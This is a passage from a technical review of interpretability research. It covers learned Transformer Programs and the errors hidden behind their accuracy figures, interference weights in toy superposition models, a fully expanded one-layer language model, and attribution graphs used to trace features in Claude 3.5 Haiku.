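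"Learning Transformer Programs" tested the method on a small in-context learning task, in which the model reads alternating letters and numbers and must recall which number followed a letter earlier. A program with two attention heads was perfectly accurate on held-out examples, and its code implemented an induction head. For harder algorithmic tasks, the programs also had heads that count matches, like RASP's selector_width. On inputs of 8 or 16 tokens, the best programs got more than 99% of tokens right on five of seven tasks, including sorting and checking brackets. On the other two, they got 98.40% on double histogram, where the model counts how many distinct tokens share each token's frequency, and 75.69% on ranking tokens by frequency.

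The learned programs were much longer than those a person would write. The best sorting program had 1,503 lines, or 635 after automatic pruning. In a smaller sorting program that Friedman and colleagues inspected, a head attended to a 1 from early positions in the sequence and to a 4 from late ones. The head therefore used a reasonable heuristic for where those numbers end up instead of a sorting algorithm.

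On language tasks, Transformer Programs did about as well as small standard transformers:

| Task (measure) | Single-word baseline | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news text (F1) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Question type (accuracy, %) | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Movie review sentiment (accuracy, %) | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective (accuracy, %) | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
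| News topic (accuracy, %) | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The baseline, which ignores word order, comes within a point of both transformers on the sentiment and subjectivity tasks, so those two tasks are a weak test of what attention contributes. The models also only predict a label in all five tasks, which is far easier than predicting the next word.

Standard transformers clearly outperformed Transformer Programs when the algorithmic tasks got harder. Friedman and colleagues raised both the vocabulary size and the maximum length from 8 to 16, and Transformer Programs fell more than 50 percentage points behind in the most difficult setting.

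To find out why, they studied string reversal, for which they could write a correct Transformer Program by hand. Training from random weights reached only about 24% accuracy. When they set all the gates and attention tables to the correct solution and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third reached 80.8%. When they trained only the gates of the second attention layer, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%. The architecture could therefore represent the solution, but training often failed to find which channel a head should read.

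### What the accuracy figures left out

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these models on nine algorithmic tasks. Earlier work had reported token accuracy, the share of output tokens that are right. Lee and colleagues also measured sequence accuracy, the share of inputs for which every scored token is right. They then changed the training recipes and searched for inputs that the resulting programs got wrong, using an automated solver or running every input up to a certain length.

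| Task | Token accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy of the final model (%) | Wrong answer found in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | No |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | No |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 | Yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 | Yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 | Yes |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 | No |
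| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 | Yes |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 | Yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 | Yes |

On addition, the model got 75.12% of tokens right but only 2.73% of whole answers. Part of the gap arises because the scoring of addition and frequency ranking counts some filler tokens after the answer, which don't measure whether the model can add.

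The new recipes changed several things at once. For addition, Lee and colleagues used more examples with a different mix of number lengths and gave the final model more heads and MLPs. For frequency ranking, they added many tied counts to the training and test data, and the 57.60% is for the model before its choices were made discrete. The figures are also the best of several runs. On double histogram, five runs of the same new recipe ranged from 32.0% to 100%.

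Making the choices discrete often reduced accuracy. In one addition run, the model reached 90.50% sequence accuracy after 71 passes through the data, while its gates were still reading mixtures. The program Lee and colleagues extracted from that checkpoint got 14.16% of the answers exactly right, even though its score ignores the filler tokens, which if anything makes its test easier. Longer training did not fully solve the problem, since the same run ended at 56.12%. On double histogram, all five runs exceeded 99.89% while their choices were soft, but four then lost accuracy as the temperature fell.

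*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) proposed changes to narrow the gap between performance and interpretability, including a smoother transition to discrete choices. When Lee and colleagues implemented these changes themselves, average token accuracy on frequency ranking fell from 81.78% to 64.98%.

### Two errors traced through the code

One histogram program scored 100% on its test set, but the solver found an input it got wrong. Given seven copies of the number 4, it should have output 7 at each position, but it output 6. The code showed that the relevant head had counted seven matches correctly. But the final classifier could output only the labels 1 to 6, because no training example had the label 7.

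Lee and colleagues added examples with counts of six and seven and retrained the whole model five times. All five new models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs. The original recipe had another fault besides the missing label. A separate model trained with that recipe failed on 42 inputs, and in 36 of them the highest count was six, which already had a label.

The results were worse for frequency ranking, which orders values from most to least common. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. The classifier scores each possible answer by adding one contribution from each variable. At the second output position, a head had correctly counted four 4s. Without this count, the correct answer, 3, scored 15.89 and 4 scored 15.80. The count then lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, which left 4 with the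 higher score. The retrained program returned 4, 1, 1, again because the classifier gave unhelpful weights to a correct count.

These traces explain particular errors, but Lee and colleagues did not recover the full ranking algorithm from either program. Each program has 96 heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines of code. A reader can look up what any variable holds and still not understand how the variables produce a ranking.

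### How much the channels contributed

Separate channels made the histogram diagnosis easy. The count had its own variable, so Lee and colleagues could find it and see that it was 7. In an ordinary stream, they would first have had to find the count's direction, and interference would have made its value harder to read accurately. The breakdown of scores in the ranking example depends less on separate channels. Once normalization is fixed, researchers can split an ordinary transformer's logits by sublayer in the same way, but they usually lack a reliable account of what each sublayer's output means.

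Much of the readability of Transformer Programs comes from restrictions other than separate channels. An MLP can be converted to a lookup table only because its inputs take a limited number of values. Two categorical variables with k values each have k² combinations. A head can be converted to a short list of "if" statements because each query value matches a single key value. Friedman and colleagues tried relaxing this rule so that a query could match several key values. In preliminary experiments, the resulting programs had similar accuracy but were harder to understand, even though their channels were just as separate.

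The restrictions on operations also account for much of the lost accuracy and added size. Without the counting heads and the MLPs that read their output, accuracy fell from 100% to 83.20% on the histogram task and from 98.40% to 55.89% on double histogram, again with fully separate channels. Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand to see what the permitted operations require. Their program for adding n-digit numbers uses n + 2 layers, because each layer passes the carry along by one digit. Their frequency ranking program needs a lookup table that grows roughly as the sequence length raised to the power of the vocabulary size, or about 262,000 entries for 8 positions and 6 symbols. With richer operations, a program could presumably do the same tasks in the same channels with fewer layers or smaller tables.

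Making the choices discrete reduced the addition checkpoint's accuracy from 90.50% to 14.16%. Its modules already wrote to separate blocks before this change, but its soft gates partly undid the separation when reading. For example, a gate with settings of 0.7 and 0.3 reads 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, which puts two variables into the same k dimensions, much as a shared stream does. The two scores are therefore not a clean comparison, because some of the original accuracy may have depended on this mixing.

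Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, relaxed a different restriction. In their Discrete Transformer every channel holds a single number, which can take any value. Attention still ends up choosing one token, and each small MLP reads only two numbers. After training, they fitted a formula to each MLP and assembled the formulas into a program. For the task of checking whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the result simplified to

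y = a + b − 2ab

where a and b are the two bits. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and had small errors on five tasks with continuous values. So the variables do not have to be discrete for the model to be readable. The narrow MLPs and hard attention remain, however, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they intentionally give up expressive power. A task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the text gets longer.

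Huang and colleagues' results with standard transformers suggest that separate channels are not always necessary either. The three-line program they recovered for finding the most frequent character in a string averages the tokens' one-hot codes and outputs the largest entry. Their sorting program has one head that looks for the smallest number above the current one, followed by an MLP that sharpens the choice. This is closer to an algorithm than the heuristics in Friedman and colleagues' sorting program, although the comparison is loose because the models generated their answers in different ways. Huang and colleagues' method failed on models of similar size that could not handle longer inputs, so the readability of small models may depend as much on the solution that training finds as on the layout of the stream.

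Isolating the effect of the channels would require training two models with the same modules and discrete choices, one with a separate block for each variable and the other with a narrow shared stream. Friedman, Lee and Zhang and their colleagues all kept the blocks separate in every model they built this way. Tracr's compression experiment comes closest because only the stream changed, but its programs were written by hand, and the experiment measured accuracy and faithfulness, not how hard the compressed model would be for a person to read.

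## Interference weights in a toy model

Transformer Programs and disentangled transformers avoid interference by giving each variable or path its own dimensions. The toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 keeps the bottleneck but omits most other parts of a transformer, including attention and the sequence of layers that add to a shared sum. Any interference in the toy model must therefore come from having too few dimensions rather than from interactions between layers.

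In 2025 Olah and colleagues used this model to study a problem that remains even when a researcher knows the direction of every feature. Some connections between features do nothing useful but can look just like useful ones.

### Five features in two dimensions

The network multiplies a list of feature values, x, by a matrix W to compress it, and then tries to rebuild the list:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

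Column i of W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

The more rarely features are active, the more of them the network stores. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with five features and two dimensions stored four of the features, as two opposite pairs, when each was inactive 80% of the time. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. This depends on the ReLU, because a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses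 at least half the variance of each.

If the five directions of the pentagon have length one, WᵀW is:

| Output | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

A perfect copy would have zeros off the diagonal. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The outputs before the ReLU are then the first column: 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative offset can remove the two small positive ones. The offset also lowers the correct output, so the network lengthens its feature directions to compensate. Making the directions about 20% longer and using an offset of about −0.45 gives outputs of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. But the same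 settings turn an input of 0.5 into 0.28, so the network underestimates weakly active features.

The errors are worse when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 both have value 1, their columns add up to 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The strongest output is feature 2, which isn't active. The pentagon is still worthwhile if this rarely happens. When each feature is active 10% of the time, two or more are active on about 8% of inputs.

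### The same network as a circuit

Elhage and colleagues treated this network as a model of how features are stored. Olah and colleagues point out that it is also a very simple circuit, in which each input should connect only to its own output, with a weight of 1. The entries of U = WᵀW are virtual weights, and the unwanted ones off the diagonal are interference weights. When features share dimensions, the weights between them must too, which Olah and colleagues call weight superposition.

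A researcher who had correctly found all five features could still misread the table. The weight from feature 1 to feature 3 is −0.81, almost as large in magnitude as the intended weights, so feature 1 appears to suppress feature 3. The intended circuit has no such step. The weight does lower output 3 when both features are active, but it is nonzero only because the five features share two dimensions and can't all be orthogonal.

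Olah had described weight superposition two years earlier in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. In that account, each ideal weight between two features becomes a matrix built from their directions, and the network's actual weight matrix is roughly the sum of these matrices. Two ideal weights interfere in proportion to the overlap between their source features times the overlap between their target features. If both overlaps are 0.3, the product is 0.09, but if the two weights share a source feature, the source overlap is 1 and the product is 0.3.

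In the 2025 note, Olah and colleagues now think that weights may sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum. Suppose two features lie in opposite directions along a single dimension, and the circuit has to double both. One weight of 2 is enough, whereas adding the two contributions would give 4. If weights do combine this way, researchers can't simply apply methods from compressed sensing, the field that recovers sparse signals from a few measurements, because those methods need the compression to be linear.

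### One hundred features and two training runs

For their first experiment, Olah and colleagues used 100 features, 20 dimensions and a density of 0.02, so each feature is active on 2% of inputs. U then has 10,000 entries, of which 100 are real weights and 9,900 should be zero.

If all the diagonal entries of U equal 1, the off-diagonal entries cannot all be zero, because U has rank 20 at most. Their typical size (root mean square) is at least 0.20. Doubling the width to 40 would lower this minimum to 0.12, and only a width of 100, with one dimension per feature, would bring it to zero.

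Olah and colleagues plotted a histogram of the weights and colored each one by its effect on the loss. The interference weights formed one large group, and the real weights formed a small one at higher values. The plot resembled one for a Hebrew text feature in a one-layer language model that Anthropic had studied earlier. They had stopped training the toy model early because this made the resemblance closer.

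They also trained a second network with a different random seed, which changed the initial weights and the training examples, and plotted each weight against its counterpart in the first network. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still did not agree. In the pentagon, for example, every solution contains the same values, 0.31 and −0.81, but chance determines which features end up next to each other.

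The features in this experiment are independent, which is unrealistic. In another version, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features, and only features from one set could be active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. These negative weights probably do little harm, since they push down outputs that should be zero anyway.

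### When size does not separate them

In the first toy model, a researcher could find the real weights by ignoring the small ones. This would not work for every feature in the language model. A feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had real and interference weights of similar size.

Olah and colleagues therefore replaced the copying task with a more complicated circuit:

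y = ReLU(Ax + v)

The network approximates it with two separate matrices, one to compress and one to expand:

y' = ReLU(W_up W_down x + b)

The toy model has 128 features and 16 dimensions. The target matrix A consists of eight blocks of 16 features, with no connections between blocks. Within a block, about one weight in ten is nonzero, with a random value between 0 and 1. This gives about 205 real weights among 16,384 virtual ones. Every entry of v is −0.1. Each input is active 30% of the time, so about 38 features have to pass through 16 dimensions at once.

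In the trained network, the real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size. Any threshold low enough to keep the small real weights would also keep many interference weights.

Olah and colleagues searched for a setup in which real and interference weights overlapped in size, two training runs were neither identical nor completely different, and the pattern lasted until training had fully converged. They did not achieve the last of these. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the toy model from the published description and, after trying various changes, found that keeping W_down fixed during training reproduced its behavior consistently. The experiment therefore shows that a bottleneck can hide real weights among interference weights of the same size, but not how often this happens in networks whose weights are all trained to convergence.

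### Two definitions

Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of interference. The first compares each virtual weight with an ideal weight, the value it would have if training could set every weight between features separately:

interference = observed weight − ideal weight

Under this definition, a single weight can be partly real. If the ideal value is 0.5 and the observed value is 0.7, the interference is 0.2.

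The second definition looks at what happens when someone removes the weight:

ΔL = loss without the weight − loss with it

A weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* mostly uses this definition, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies it to a trained transformer.

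The two definitions can disagree. In the pentagon with lengthened directions, each diagonal weight is 1.45 and the ideal is 1. The first definition counts the extra 0.45 as interference, even though it compensates for the negative offset, while the second counts the whole weight as real. Correlated features, such as "Christmas" and "December" in Vompa's example, can cause a larger disagreement because their overlap can strengthen both signals. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also describes this effect. An ideal copying circuit would have no weights between the two features, but removing those weights from the compressed network would make it worse.

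Removing one weight at a time can also be misleading. If two interference weights cancel each other, removing either one raises the loss, so both appear real even though removing both would not raise it. Arora and colleagues therefore remove many weights together and measure the loss with the remaining weights.

### Cheap substitutes

Applying either definition to every weight in a large model would take too much memory or computation, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic has trained transcoders (which re-express a model's MLPs in terms of features) with tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions. Even 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. The first definition would require storing a weight for each connection, about 200 terabytes at two bytes per weight,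 and then training these weights on a large amount of data. The second needs less memory but requires a separate test for each weight, which may take even more computation.

Olah and colleagues tested four cheaper scores for the weight from input j to output i. Arora and colleagues write them out as follows, where E is the average over the data:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Size | U_ij |
| Expected attribution | U_ij × E[x_j, counted as 0 when output i is inactive] |
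| Target-weighted attribution | U_ij × E[y'_i x_j] / E[y'_i] |
| Frequency | Share of inputs on which j and i are both active |

Both attribution scores are higher for weights that often contribute to an active output, and the target-weighted score also increases with the strength of that output. Olah and colleagues used the second definition as the ground truth, counting a weight as real if ΔL was above 0.0001. They first measured how many of the real weights each score found and how many false ones it included. The scores looked much more promising when each real weight was counted in proportion to its effect on the loss, which suggests that the weights they missed were mostly unimportant.

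The last three scores all give zero to a weight whose only effect is to keep an output inactive, because the source and the output are never active together. This toy can't expose that weakness because the real weights in A are all positive.

Arora and colleagues got far better results by learning the scores. Their method keeps only the highest-scoring weights, varies how many it keeps, and adjusts the scores to minimize the resulting loss. With the right number of weights removed, the network's loss was lower than before, so some of the interference had been reducing accuracy. But deleting individual entries from U generally raises its rank above 16, which the bottleneck doesn't allow. The method also needs a score for every virtual weight, so it has the same problem of scale.

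For large models, Olah and colleagues suggest computing the exact measures for a small sample of weights and using them to check the scores that take less compute.

### Whether alignment research can ignore them

Separating real weights from interference weights would be most useful if researchers could then ignore the interference. Olah and colleagues think whether they can depends on their purpose. Interference weights may be one cause of adversarial examples, like the slightly altered inputs that fooled Stevinson and colleagues' classifiers, so anyone studying robustness has to include them. For alignment, which Olah and colleagues describe as the priority of interpretability, they think the real weights quite likely matter much more, because interference is essentially noise that training did not favor.

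They say they are not fully convinced of this, and they ask readers to treat the entire note with low confidence, like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The distinction between alignment and robustness is also not entirely clean, because an attacker who exploits interference could get a model to do something its developers had trained it to refuse, and an analysis of the real weights alone might miss this. Olah and colleagues think that whether researchers can understand a whole model through its weights, and not just its behavior on one input at a time, may depend on whether they can safely ignore interference weights.

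## A trained one-layer language model with every virtual weight written out

Olah and colleagues chose the circuit that their second toy network had to learn, so they knew which weights it should have. Nobody knows this for a model trained on ordinary text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson trained a language model small enough that they could write out all its virtual weights and estimate how much each one affects its predictions. At least one of the largest weights only made the predictions worse. Deleting most of the weights had little effect on the loss, but tens of millions remained, too many for anyone to read.

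### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

The model has one attention sublayer with four heads, one MLP with 1,024 neurons, and a residual stream of width 256. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Of its 2.9 million parameters, 2.1 million are in the embedding and unembedding matrices. It has no normalization, so its virtual weights are exact, without the changing scale factor that complicates them in most transformers.

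Input tokens and logits are easy to interpret because each stands for a known piece of text. Neurons are harder, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP and its 1,024 neurons with a transcoder, a network with 4,096 features that takes the same input as the MLP and is trained to predict its output. Training also penalizes the transcoder for having many features active at once, which tends to make each feature respond to something more specific.

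Transcoders also make connections easier to calculate. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) inserted transcoders and similar modules into a model and showed that this makes the paths between features through its MLPs strictly linear. A researcher can then calculate the strength of a connection by multiplying matrices, without approximating the MLP's nonlinear function.

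The transcoder doesn't copy the MLP perfectly. For each token, Turner and colleagues calculated the transcoder's error and added it back to the logits, so the expanded model's output exactly matches the original's. They did not assign this correction to any weight.

They then multiplied out the matrices along every route through the model. The input is one of 4,096 tokens at one of 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible input entries. This gives six families of virtual weights:

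| Connection | Size of table | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20.97 |
| Input to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20.97 |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.78 |
| Input to input, for attention scores | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.86 |
| Input to logits through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.89 |
| Input to features through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.89 |

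The virtual weights total about 331 million, more than 100 times the original model's parameter count. Much of this expansion is the one in Nichani and colleagues' equivalence theorem, applied to a real model. Each head's table of attention scores is the matrix ZᵀAZ, where Z = [E, P], and attention averages uncompressed lists of tokens and positions, as it does in a disentangled transformer. But the larger tables contain no new information, since each has rank at most 256, or at most 64 if it passes through a head.

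### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two things about a weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the outputs with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ × E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists what the weight adds to each logit, Var_p is the variance of those amounts under the output probabilities p, and E is the average over a large body of text. For a weight w that leads straight to the logit of token j, this becomes

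effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the source. For an input token, s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise.

Suppose w is 2 and the source is active. If the model gives token j a probability of 10%, the weight scores 0.18 nats at that point in the text. If the probability is one in a million, it scores 0.000002 nats. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never a plausible next token when its source is active.

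For weights that lead to a feature, Turner and colleagues also recalculated whether the feature would be active without the weight, so their score includes weights that keep a feature switched off, unlike the attribution scores from the toy model. For attention scores, removing a weight shifts attention from one position to others, which matters only if those positions affect the logits differently.

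Helpfulness is the ΔL of the toy model, the average rise in loss when a weight is removed. For a weight leading straight to the logit of token j, it is the average over the text of

log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × (1 if j is the correct next token, otherwise 0)

With w = 2 and p_j = 1%, the weight raises the loss by about 0.009 nats each time j is wrong and lowers it by 1.99 nats each time j is right, so one correct prediction makes up for about 230 incorrect ones. A useful weight may therefore slightly raise the loss nearly every time it is active, and measuring whether it helps on average takes a great deal of text.

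Turner and colleagues could estimate effectiveness for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens, because it takes little compute. Helpfulness takes little compute only for weights that lead straight to the logits, so for the model as a whole they estimated it on random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

### Where the largest weights lead

The training data include some academic titles in capitals, and the model has learned to complete "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", with "E". The model adds scores from three routes to make this prediction. The direct route from the current token and its position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention route to "ely", and the MLP route to "ATION". All three also give "E" a fairly high score, and its total is the highest.

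The largest direct weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. The second term of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero, and the first is negative for any positive weight, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because the other routes give "utions" a low score. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the others near the top were also plausible endings in capitals.

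The large weight from "IN" to "utions" only does harm, but training could not set it independently of other weights. The 256 numbers in the embedding of "IN" also determine how it relates to every other possible next token, and the 256 in the unembedding of "utions" also determine how that token relates to every other token that might precede it. Turner and colleagues argue that nothing would have pushed the weight to grow large if training could have set it directly. This seems right, but they trained only one width, so they could not check whether the weight shrinks in a wider stream. The model was also undertrained, since it was trained on about 98 million tokens, each used once, and its loss was still falling at the end. Some of its harmful weights may be errors that more training would have removed.

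Large weights are sometimes helpful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

A feature for word endings in French and other European languages falls between these two cases. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script, and most of these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but other harmful weights stay mixed in with the helpful ones near the top.

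The most complicated example is a feature that activates on line breaks in blocks of declarations, which are common in Java and C# code. Its largest positive incoming weights come from positions, but it depends less on how far into the text the line break occurs than those weights alone would imply. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The remainder is at most about 30% of the input required to activate the feature.

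The feature's most effective incoming weights come from whitespace tokens and the line break, so reading the largest positive weights first would give a wrong explanation of how it works. Attention collects evidence from earlier tokens, such as "public", that the text is code, whether the current token is a line break or a space. Strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep the feature off for those tokens. The line break's own weight is small, so it does not suppress the feature.

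### What pruning removes

Turner and colleagues then deleted weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had not used for training or scoring:

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.011 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 50 million |

The model's loss before pruning was 3.38. An increase of 0.07 means that the probability it gives to the correct token falls by about 7% on average. Removing the smallest weights instead hurt performance far more at every level of pruning. Even with the better ranking, performance suffered badly when Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, which is about the number of parameters in the original model.

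Most of the weights this procedure removes have little effect, helpful or harmful. To see where the harmful weights are, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness. In each of the six families, the most effective weights were all helpful, and the top one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed and could not be distinguished by effectiveness. That may be why the loss rose at each of these levels, whereas in the toy model Arora and colleagues reduced the loss below its starting point by learning which weights to remove.

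A better filter would rank weights by helpfulness. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and about 13% had no effect. Noise around zero would also make about half of the active weights look helpful, so the 47.6% alone is not very informative. But if we count only weights with a statistically significant effect, tens of percent of the sample were still helpful, which means tens of millions of weights in the whole model.

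Most of the 331 million virtual weights contribute very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of them, or about 8 million, would provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6%, or about 45 million, would provide 99%. Even the smaller set is nearly three times as large as the original model. It could still be worth having if a reader could understand each weight in it, but nobody knows which 8 million weights it contains, because finding out would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million.

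These percentages also depend on measuring one weight at a time. If the sample is representative, the individual effects of all the helpful weights sum to about 6.1 nats. The whole model does only 4.94 nats better than guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens, so the effects are not additive. The same calculation gives about 0.5 nats for the total harm from harmful weights. That figure is a very rough guide to how much interference reduces the model's accuracy, because measurement noise and unfinished training also contribute to it.

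### Why so many weights remain

Turner and colleagues think the remaining density is due more to the basis, the set of units they chose to describe the model with, than to the model itself. A table with one row per token can make a simple rule look complicated. Suppose 1,500 tokens end a word and 2,000 tokens begin one, and the model has learned that a new word follows the end of the last one. This rule takes 3 million weights if it is written from token to token, but only 3,501 if it is written with two categories, "ends a word" and "begins a word" (1,500 weights into the first, 2,000 out of the second and one between them).

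The 3 million weights in this example are not interference. If they are all equal, their table has rank 1, and the rule needs only one dimension of the stream. Widening the stream or giving each sublayer a separate channel would not remove them. Interference does make the tiny model harder to read, though much of it is easy to filter out. Separating the stream would not be enough to make the model readable.

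That conclusion is not certain, because removing weights after training is different from training without the bottleneck. Some of the weights counted as helpful may exist only to cancel interference from others, and a wider model would need neither. It might also learn different features. Turner and colleagues expect that no method of ranking the weights would do much better than theirs in this basis, but they did not test what a model with a less crowded stream would learn.

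Their choice of units has other weaknesses. Several of the transcoder's features still respond to unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably each do more than one job. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are essentially individual neurons, although it also describes features for the word "red" that combine several neurons into something more specific. If many of the tiny model's features are also close to its neurons, the change of basis achieved less than the larger number of features suggests. These weaknesses don't affect the "utions" example, which involves only tokens and logits.

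Parameter decomposition is one candidate for a better basis. It splits a network's weights into components, only a few of which matter for any given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) addresses the problem in language models. An early version of the method recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including some with features in superposition. But Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether the method separates intended connections from interference when the interference is known. Turner and colleagues expect the components to have interference weights too, because they still pass information through the shared stream.

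The experiment also leaves out much of what makes the shared stream difficult, because the model has only one layer. No MLP reads another's output, and no later layer can correct an error or make it worse. However, the model's tokens are not unusually crowded, with 16 vocabulary tokens per stream dimension compared with about 31 in Llama 3 8B.

### Attribution graphs as a way around the problem

Anthropic had encountered interference weights in much larger models. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They replaced the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

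In the research model, one feature prompts the model to name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no obvious relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections by target-weighted attribution, which scales each weight by how strongly the two features are active together. Olah and colleagues later tested this score, among others, in the toy model. After the sorting, more of the top connections made sense, including one to a feature for Ultimate frisbee. But some connections ranked high despite tiny virtual weights, so the ranking partly reflected which features tend to occur together, not how strongly the model connects them.

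Turner and colleagues report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights join features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues' published measurements come from the 18-layer model, where they sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections against about 150 million tokens. Very few of the smallest weights joined features that were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that were never active together. Ameisen and colleagues say this suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because the sample may have lacked text in which those features work together. A large negative weight is harder to judge, because it may prevent the two features from being active together.

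Their solution was to study one prompt at a time. An attribution graph shows the features that are active on a particular prompt, along with the input tokens, the likely outputs and the transcoder's errors. The strength of each connection is

activation of the source × weight from source to target

where the weight includes paths through attention. If the source is inactive, the connection is zero, and inactive targets are left off the graph. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which can form about 450 trillion pairs. On average, only 235 are active at any token, and these form about 27,000 pairs. A weight between two features that are never active together therefore never appears, however large it is. Interference between active features does appear, but in that case it is part of what produced the output. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference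 weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

However, each graph explains only one prompt and treats the attention weights as given, which can hide the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph showed that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared earlier, but it left out the matching step by which an induction head finds that token. Because the graphs include only active features, they also omit features whose suppression matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them.

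Weights that apply across prompts are easier to read when the subject is narrow. Ameisen and colleagues selected features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems and looked only at the connections among them. Most made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had a positive weight to features for sums ending in 5. This selection removes much of the interference without changing the model, because it excludes nearly all the unrelated features that share the stream.

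A feature's connections can also show what it does when its activity alone does not. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and look almost the same by the usual descriptions. Suppressing one feature changed the model's answer about the color of grass from green to red, but suppressing the other did not. Target-weighted attribution showed that the second feature led mostly to features for color codes on web pages, and suppressing it did change the model's answer to a question about the code for green.

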